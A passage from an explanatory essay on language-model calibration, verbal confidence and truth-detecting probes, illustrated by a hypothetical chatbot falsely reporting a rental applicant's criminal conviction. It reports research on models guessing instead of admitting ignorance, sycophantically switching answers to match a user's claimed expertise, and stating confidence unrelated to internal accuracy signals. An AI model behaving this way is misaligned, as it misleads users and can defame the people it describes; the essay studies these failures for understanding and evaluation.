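|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.9 or 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Always gives 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

ECE favours the model that never varies. The Brier score slightly favours the other one, because it also rewards discrimination.

Cacioli (2026) found the reverse failure in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, after retraining a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, to state its confidence in answers to trivia questions. The retrained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so the figures separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.774) but were badly wrong as probabilities. A lawyer who found "5%" beside the claim about the applicant's conviction might tell a court that the model gave the claim almost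 no chance of being true, although more than a fifth of the answers marked 5% in the experiment were right.

### Three ways to get a number

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure a model's confidence by reading off its output probabilities for A, B, C and D. For open questions, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed another method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model write an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They found large models fairly well calibrated when the questions were suitably worded. Unlike the probability of the word "fraud", this measure allows for the possibility that the person has a clean record.

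When researchers look for agreement among repeated answers instead, counting identical sentences would miss agreement in different words, so Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023 to group answers by meaning first. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls into meaning *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ × ln *p*ₖ

Suppose the chatbot answers the landlord's question ten times. Five answers report a fraud conviction, three a theft conviction and two a clean record. The semantic entropy is about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers reported fraud, even in different words. Entropy is not a probability, so someone has to check past answers to find out how often the model is right at each level of entropy.

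Kalai and colleagues give a good example of how disagreement between a model's answers can reveal that it is guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. Its first answer could be read as 3 July or 7 March, although they had asked for the day first. It then gave 15 June and 1 January. All three answers were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

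Agreement among repeated answers is less useful for catching a mistake that the model makes every time. If the training text had contained a false rumour about the applicant, all ten answers might repeat it. Cacioli reported an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for repeated answers, but he scored each question by how many of ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key that the landlord does not have.

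The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works through any chat window. The answer is its stated confidence. Before retraining, Cacioli's model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Its stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than a measure based on its output probabilities (AUROC 0.554 against 0.701). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in three other small models on mathematics questions. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers, and they stated high confidence in wrong answers too.

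### Calibrated models that still invent things

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became the standard source for the warning that post-training can make a model less well calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated when it had only learned to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries out answers and developers reward some of them.

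Kalai and colleagues, who reprint the GPT-4 charts, explain why a model trained only to predict text should be calibrated. Training penalises the model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives too much probability to everything it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the penalty. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty, so few such improvements should remain by the end. However, they prove calibration only at a single threshold between likely and unlikely text, which is a weaker property than a low ECE. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so it may not preserve even this weaker property.

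Calibration did not keep models honest before post-training, however, because a calibrated model can still produce one falsehood after another. If it has no information about a man's birthday, it gives every date a probability of about 1/365. The software then picks a date, and the model produces a specific claim that is almost certainly false, even though its internal confidence was exactly right.

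Kalai and colleagues predict how often a model will be wrong about obscure facts. Their theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's date does not help with anyone else's. The prediction depends on the singleton rate, which is the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. This draws on Alan Turing's idea that if a naturalist catches many species only once, there are probably many more she has not caught. For a model trained only to predict text, the error rate on these facts should be at least about the singleton rate, minus some small corrections that include the model's miscalibration. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

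Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it. But the applicant for the flat might appear in only one local news item in that text, or not at all. A developer could therefore predict, without testing the model, that it would be unreliable about people like him.

### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, it often doesn't because of the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a chance *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p*, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked were scored this way. The tenth gave partial credit for admitting ignorance, but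 possibly less than for a decent answer with invented details.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the AI models that developers use as judges. These models tend to rate longer answers higher and sometimes mark a fluent falsehood as correct, much as the human raters DeVilling describes reward confidence.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from marking. A model may invent a criminal conviction because it lacks the information, because training rewarded guessing, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues do not separate these causes by experiment, and proposes doing so by comparing questions about real but obscure things with questions that have no answer. The model should be about equally ignorant in both cases, but what counts as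 an honest answer differs. Which cause is responsible could matter to a court, since a developer has more control over what it rewards than over what people have written about a private individual.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues would print the penalty for a wrong answer in the test instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of

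*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model with a 0.95 chance of being right can expect 0.5 points from answering, while one with a 0.54 chance can expect to lose 3.6. An auditor could vary the threshold and check whether the model starts declining at the right point, without ever asking it for a number. *I-CALM* (2026) tries something similar outside testing, by stating the payoffs in the prompt given to a model that developers have not retrained.

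Some organisations that rank models have since started to reward restraint. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gives 10% of its main index to accuracy on a set of factual questions and 5% to avoiding wrong answers when the model could have declined to answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the headline score of a separate ranking of models built to make decisions. A right answer now scores between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, depending on the model's confidence. The same ranking tests whether a model's probabilities stay consistent when a question is reworded or negated. If they don't, each side in a lawsuit could word the question to get a figure that favours it.

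The firm's factual test also shows how often leading models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Published | Guessing rate |
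|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | October 2026 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

These error rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%. Its wrong guesses were therefore under 5% of the total, and about 93% of the answers it gave were right. A model with the same knowledge but GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would have been wrong on about 25% of all questions, and only about 70% of its answers would have been right.

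Leading models differ in how often they guess, which suggests that a model can be capable without guessing often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the main index partly to fewer hallucinations, so frequent guessing may even have become a handicap. Still, answering more and guessing less seem somewhat at odds, since Carbon got 10 percentage points more of the questions right than Argon and also guessed more often. None of these rates measures calibration directly, because the test records whether a model answered, not how confident it was.

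### Paying for calibrated confidence

If rewards can teach a model to guess, they might also teach it to report its uncertainty. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a confidence *p* after each answer. They gave it a reward of 2*p* − *p*² if the answer was right and −*p*² if it was wrong. This equals one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score. A model that is right 54% of the time earns an average of about 0.29 by stating 0.54 but only about 0.16 by stating 0.9, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its reward.

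On the paper's questions, the training reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.358. Before the training, the model stated a confidence above 0.7 in 88.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 3.9% afterwards. It still got nearly two thirds of the questions wrong, but its confidence now gave some indication that an answer might be wrong.

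Wang and colleagues found a weakness in this kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the answers it produces, and most models rarely give a low confidence, so they learn little about when to give one. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the same reward, its ECE improved but its AUROC did not. The model had learned to choose among a few high confidence figures so that its average confidence matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

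The proposed solution, CalibSFT, is an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question from the model and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. Training examples are then chosen so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns its confidence from all the examples but its reasoning only from the correct ones, so that training doesn't reinforce its mistakes.

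The researchers tested CalibSFT on 16 benchmarks, eight in mathematics, the subject of the training, and eight in general knowledge and reasoning. It improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, and average accuracy rose slightly. The figures below are for the reward described above, with ECE in percentage points and AUROC out of 100.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other subjects |
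|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 34.4 | 46.9 | 71.9 | 65.7 |
| CalibSFT alone | 14.2 | 25.5 | 79.9 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 14.5 | 31.2 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 8.6 | 18.2 | 86.3 | 71.3 |

The GPT-4 result therefore looks like a consequence of what developers rewarded, not an inevitable effect of post-training. The last row is less reassuring for the landlord than for a mathematics student, because an average gap of 18 points remained outside mathematics, where the other four methods did about as well. The second row shows that calibration can improve while discrimination worsens. On other subjects, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but made the model slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

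Cacioli's small experiment supports the same lesson about low confidence. His preregistered first attempt trained the model only on questions it usually got right, and its stated confidence became even less informative. Its stated confidence improved after he put the questions it had failed back in, a change he made after seeing the first result. That change also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia by 7.5 points.

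### Whether a good hit rate is a reasonable ground

Suppose the training succeeds completely, so that when a model makes 1,000 claims at a confidence of 0.9, 900 of them are right. Most of the 1,000 claims are about famous people, but 100 are about private people like the applicant.

| Subject of the claims | Claims | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 900 | 846 | 94% | 90% |
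| Private people | 100 | 54 | 54% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet it is wrong about private people almost half the time. Its slight underconfidence about famous people offsets its overconfidence about everyone else. The Brier score reflects this problem only slightly. It is 0.090 for these claims, and would be about 0.076 if the model had given 0.94 to the claims about famous people and 0.54 to the others. The 0.090 score alone doesn't show that the error rate is higher for private people.

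The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Facts about private people are the most likely to appear once or never in training text, and Wang and colleagues found that confidence fell much less than accuracy as questions got harder.

A developer might still defend the claim about the applicant by saying that the system that produced it is right nine times out of ten. A success rate is an unusual reason to offer, but it has some value. A doctor who relies on a blood test may know roughly how often it is right without knowing how it works. Philosophers known as reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. But if the doctor knew that the test often failed in pregnant women, she could not reasonably quote its overall success rate to a pregnant patient.

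It is hard to decide which success rate applies to the claim about the applicant, because the claim belongs to several classes: all claims the model makes with 0.9 confidence, claims about private people, and claims about the criminal records of private people with common surnames. The model's accuracy may differ across these classes, and each figure can be correct. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Narrowing the class does not solve it, because the narrowest class contains only the claim itself, which is either true or false, and the applicant's lawsuit would be about that one claim.

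One reply is to demand calibration inside narrower groups as well. For every group *g* on an agreed list, the requirement would be

P(claim is true | confidence = *c*, group = *g*) = *c*

Computer scientists use the term multicalibration for a demanding version of this, in which the groups may be numerous and overlap. Requiring it would be a real improvement. The model in the example would fail, and to pass it would have to separate the two kinds of claim and give those about private people a confidence of about 0.54. Hardly anyone would think that level of confidence an adequate ground for telling a landlord that a man is a criminal.

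The confidence required depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues gives a rough guide. If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is 0.99. They concede that matching penalties to real harm would be impractical for general tests, since the harm varies with the problem and the user.

Small groups also provide too little data to measure calibration precisely. With 100 claims about private people, an observed accuracy of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 64%. If testers divide those claims into ten groups of ten, a model that is right half the time will get between two and eight right in nearly every group, which is too wide a range to show much about any of them. Testers also need to know which claims are true, and they may have no lawful way to check the criminal records of private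 people. Finally, someone would have to choose the groups before the dispute. Otherwise, the claimant's expert could look for a group in which the model did badly, and the developer's expert for one in which it did well.

None of this replaces a court record, so confidence may be more useful as a prompt to check a claim than as a ground for believing it. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to insert a marker in its reasoning wherever it was unsure of a fact, and used a probe on its activations at each marker to decide whether to search for more information. The system triggered a search for 88% of the wrong answers in one set of questions, compared with 15% before training. A search could find the document that the applicant's accuser should have had. But the applicant has no conviction to find, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards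 a guess when the search finds nothing.

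## Can a probe read what a model takes to be true?

A claimant who wants evidence of a model's belief that is independent of its answers has to look at its activations. Since about 2022, researchers have been training probes on these activations to separate true statements from false ones. The probes do this almost perfectly in some conditions and little better than chance in others.

### How researchers build a probe

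Building a probe starts with statements already known to be true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 simple statements about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They fed each one to a model and recorded the activations at the last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so only that token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement at each of 32 layers.

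The researchers then pick a layer and fit a logistic classifier to some of the statements, in this case 1,116 of them. If *h* is the list of numbers for one statement and *μ* is the average list over the training statements, the probe's estimate is

P(true | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*h* − *μ*)))

Here *w* is another list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number in *h* − *μ* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting *w* until the true training statements get high probabilities and the false ones low. The finished *w* is the truth direction. The researchers then test the probe on the 478 statements left out of the fitting.

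Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, which here measures how well the probe ranks true statements above false ones. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a result near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. Such a probe would work well with its labels swapped, but only someone who already knew which statements were true could tell that the labels needed swapping.

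AUROC measures only ranking, so a court can't use it to decide what score should count as a sign that the model took a claim to be false. Even at an AUROC of 0.7, a false statement outscores a true one about three times in ten.

### Finding a direction without labels

Labels limit what researchers can do, because they can label only facts that they know. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a claim and its negation have opposite truth values. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and fitted a probe to the activations for both. If the probe's outputs for the pair are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

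(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports that Burns and colleagues often reached an accuracy above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. That would be what a claimant needs, since it suggests that a model can contain a better answer than the one it gives.

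The method has two weaknesses, which Levinstein and Herrmann also describe. First, training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model may be, so the probe's outputs are not credences. A pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Second, the probe can reach a low loss by tracking a property other than truth. A probe that gave 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to every sentence containing "not" would have no loss.

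Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide the difference between plain and negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, an older Meta model, with simple sentences about science and companies, the probes still detected it. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. Accuracy across the experiments was between 50% and 57%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a more general risk that even after the adjustment removes the grammatical difference, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

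### The trouble with "not"

Probes trained on labels had the same problem. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, to train and test probes. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the experiment, their probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing.

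They then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and added 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts was still only 53% to 60%. A probe could be trained on "The earth orbits the sun" and still be unreliable on "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but wasn't truth itself.

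Later work has largely explained this failure. Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that a model's activations contain two directions. One separates true from false whatever the grammar, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on plain sentences picks up a mixture of the two. Their classifier, which separates the two directions, was 94% accurate on simple statements. Vicidomini reproduced the effect in a small Alibaba model in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

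A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10, but that the problem disappeared in the middle layers. An expert witness who had looked only at layer 7 could have seen excellent results on plain sentences and sincerely told a court that a true denial was false.

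### The case for a general truth signal

The explanation of the negation failure gives some reason to hope that models do represent truth internally and that early probes detected it poorly. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that a direction found with one set of statements also separated true from false statements in other sets. But the probes may have been picking up clues in the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training ordinary text classifiers on the same statements, using only short runs of letters and words and no activations.

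For statements comparing two numbers, the text classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate, so a probe trained and tested on those statements proves very little. But wording cannot explain how much better the probes did than the text classifiers when tested on a new subject. After training on number comparisons, a text classifier scored 49% on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 97%. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, a text classifier scored 50% on negated translations, while the probes scored 96% to 99%.

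Poulis and colleagues report a similar result for arithmetic and cities, subjects that overlap even less. Statements about the two have almost nothing in common except that each can be right or wrong. A probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. This rose to 1.0 when the researchers first asked the model in the prompt whether the statement was correct.

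Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, covered a wider range of subjects. They trained a separate probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and carried over well to the other four. If early probes failed because researchers trained them on narrow material, broader training might fix the remaining failures as it fixed negation. In that case, a probe trained on cities, sums and novels could give useful evidence about a claim by the landlord's chatbot that a man has a conviction.

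### Wording and difficulty

The statements in these experiments are short, cleanly written and mostly about well-documented things. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of statements but kept their subject. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and reordered the words to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*. They used more than 2,000 probes across ten models and four sets of questions. They measured how unfamiliar a statement had become by its perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability.

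They also trained new probes on the altered statements. A drop in performance would then suggest that the model itself no longer separated true from false as cleanly, not just that an old probe had failed to generalize. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was at least 0.96, but it fell steadily as the text became less familiar. It fell about as fast on questions the model normally answered correctly. Asking the model directly whether a statement was true, and using the probability of its answer, was even less robust to these changes than the probes were.

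Negation was the exception, since fresh probes handled it without loss. Haller and colleagues conclude that the earlier failure lay in the trained probes, not the models. This supports the hopeful view on negation, but the other results suggest that better probes won't solve everything. A larger model may not help either, since the decline was steepest in the largest one tested, with 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that some of the alterations were artificial, and few people fill their questions with stray punctuation, but typos and unusual phrasing are common in messages to a chatbot.

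The signal also weakens as questions get harder. Poulis and colleagues asked whether exactly two of the cities in a list were in a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model had the same geographical knowledge in both cases, but the longer lists required it to keep count. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A claim about a criminal record can require similar steps, such as working out which of two men with the same name a report describes.

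### Claims the model makes up itself

Researchers wrote the statements in most of these tests, but the claim about the applicant was written by the chatbot. Vicidomini's results suggest that a probe would do worse on facts a model doesn't know. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of statements about common facts that the small model could reproduce. Its AUROC was 0.854 on another set, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of those facts. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the model's lack of knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

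Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested probes on models' own answers. A probe can do well at this by relying on answer length, for instance, because wrong answers tend to be longer. To prevent this, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was the right verdict. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's style nor the added word was enough on its own to tell whether the verdict was right. The researchers trained the probes on trivia questions and tested them on two other question sets, including PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. They measured performance by AUROC.

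| Model | Probe | New trivia questions | HaluEval | PopQA (obscure subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Conventional | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conventional | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Conventional | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

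The balanced probes did better in five of the six tests on new question sets, so these small models seem to carry some general signal of whether their answers are correct. The conventional probes read a different token, which may explain part of the gap. The signal is weak, though, especially in cases like the applicant's. The PopQA scores may also slightly understate the probes' performance, because the models often asked for clarification and the automatic marking counted that as a wrong answer.

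A weak sign of error may reflect only that the question was hard, not that the model took its own answer to be false. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in a model's reasoning, activations add little to predictions of which questions it will get wrong once the question's difficulty is known. They still help to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which is better evidence of something specific to the claim. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with predictions based only on features of the prompt. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall. Within the obscure questions it was 2.5 points less accurate, a difference small enough to be noise. The paper's suggested explanation is that correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need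 not represent".

Probes do slightly better in other comparisons. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that activations improved on information from the output on multiple-choice questions, by 0.029 AUROC for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gains on a second task were below 0.005, but the output alone already gave a near-perfect score there.

When a model invents a criminal conviction for a man, a low probe score could mean at least two things. The model may contain some sign that this particular man has no conviction, or the question may be of a kind that the model tends to get wrong. In the second case, the model is like a reporter who prints a tip from a certain pub, knowing that his tips from there are often bad. He may have been careless, but he did not know that this tip was false. Whether what he knew amounted to serious doubt would depend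 on how often the tips were bad.

### Common opinion and the user's expectations

A high score is also ambiguous, because a probe can pass tests on settled facts by tracking what people commonly believe. If a false rumour about the applicant's conviction had spread online, such a probe might score the claim as true.

That result would not necessarily be a mistake, because a good measure of a model's belief should score a false claim as true whenever the model believes it. But researchers grade probes against the facts, so they would mark down a probe that correctly reported a model's false beliefs. High accuracy on things the model knows well cannot show whether a probe measures truth or belief, because the two agree there. They differ only where the model is mistaken, which is also where court cases arise.

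Ying and colleagues include fiction in their tests, which raises a related doubt. They count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, which is right as a remark about Tolkien's novel but false as history. A probe that gives this statement a high score may be tracking whatever is correct to say in the context, which includes the user.

Ying and colleagues examined this with sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please someone. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics doctorate, and named a preferred answer. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at distinguishing cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own. The landlord would create much the same situation if she wrote that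 she was a solicitor and was fairly sure the man had a fraud conviction.

Post-training seems to make this worse, as it does calibration, and the post-trained model is the one people talk to. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before post-training and 0.62 afterwards.

In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the statements that followed were either true or false. Since the user expected falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as the lies. Under that labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score near 1. The ordinary probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

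A probe trained on all the material together did well on every set, including the sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it. This favours probes, because it means the earlier failures did not come from missing information. But the labels reverse in the set with the dishonest character, so a probe that succeeds on every set must have learned something closer to whether a statement suits the situation than to whether it is literally true. Ying and colleagues also warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

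In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that a probe's reading can reverse during a conversation. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers, the scores reversed. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the data used to fit the direction, and the new direction's scores did not reverse under that instruction.

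They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The scores for basic science questions were still correct, but on questions about chakras, false answers now scored as more factual than true ones. When a script had two models argue over whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Plainly fictional science-fiction stories had much less effect. The scores changed less in smaller models, and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter version.

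Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, but they think the pattern fits role play better than a change of belief. If they are right, a probe applied to a chatbot playing a dishonest letting agent might pick up what is true according to the agent. The probe's readings on science questions stayed stable, but that only partly reassures a developer or a claimant, because the disputed claim is nearly always about the subject of the conversation.

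### Information the model has but does not use

Even a perfectly accurate probe might be reading something that plays no part in what the model writes. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a man who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. A probe may similarly turn a model's activations into accurate answers that the model never acts on.

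The way to find out is to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as in the umbrella example. Ying and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 factual questions. They pushed the activations along a truth direction and measured how far the model then favoured the correct answer over a wrong one:

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering the model along directions specific to one subject raised this figure by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. Steering it along the general direction lowered the figure by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%, even though that direction separated true statements from false ones in every subject.

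These effects were small and rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. Ying and colleagues suggest the effects were small because their general direction mixed factual truth with sycophancy, while the test covered only facts. The general direction may also be a blend of several specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the model's answers. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

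Suppose a chatbot said that an applicant had a criminal conviction while a probe scored that claim as false. If the model made no use of the information the probe detected, the chatbot was like a letting agent who never opened the clean record check in his office drawer. The agent was careless, but he did not lie, because the check had no influence on what he said. To argue for more than carelessness, a claimant would want a direction that affects the model's answers about criminal records. Subject-specific directions are the best candidates so far, but finding one would require many labelled examples of people with and without convictions. The general direction needs no such examples, but it is the one with the least evidence that the model uses it.

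## Does a model say what its internal state indicates?

A letting agent who tells the landlord he is certain about a conviction, while privately giving it an even chance, is not speaking in good faith, even if the conviction turns out to be real, because he expresses more certainty than he has. Researchers can look for a similar gap in a language model by comparing its stated confidence with its internal confidence. They often find one, but it is much less clear that it amounts to insincerity.

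### Two directions that barely meet

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) measured the gap in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used one prompt that asked a model only to answer a question, and another that asked only how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it could answer correctly.

To find the direction in the model's activations that encodes accuracy, the researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They fitted a linear probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the answer-only prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's scores correlated at 0.80 with the share of correct answers, although the prompt didn't ask about confidence. A second probe predicted the figure the model stated when asked only for its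 confidence.

Each probe has a direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *a* and *b* agree:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the directions for accuracy and stated confidence, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so these two are about as similar as expected by chance.

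Two probes at right angles can still give correlated readings, so that result doesn't prove the signals are unrelated. Miao and Ungar therefore took the activations and removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, so stated confidence seems to depend very little on the accuracy signal.

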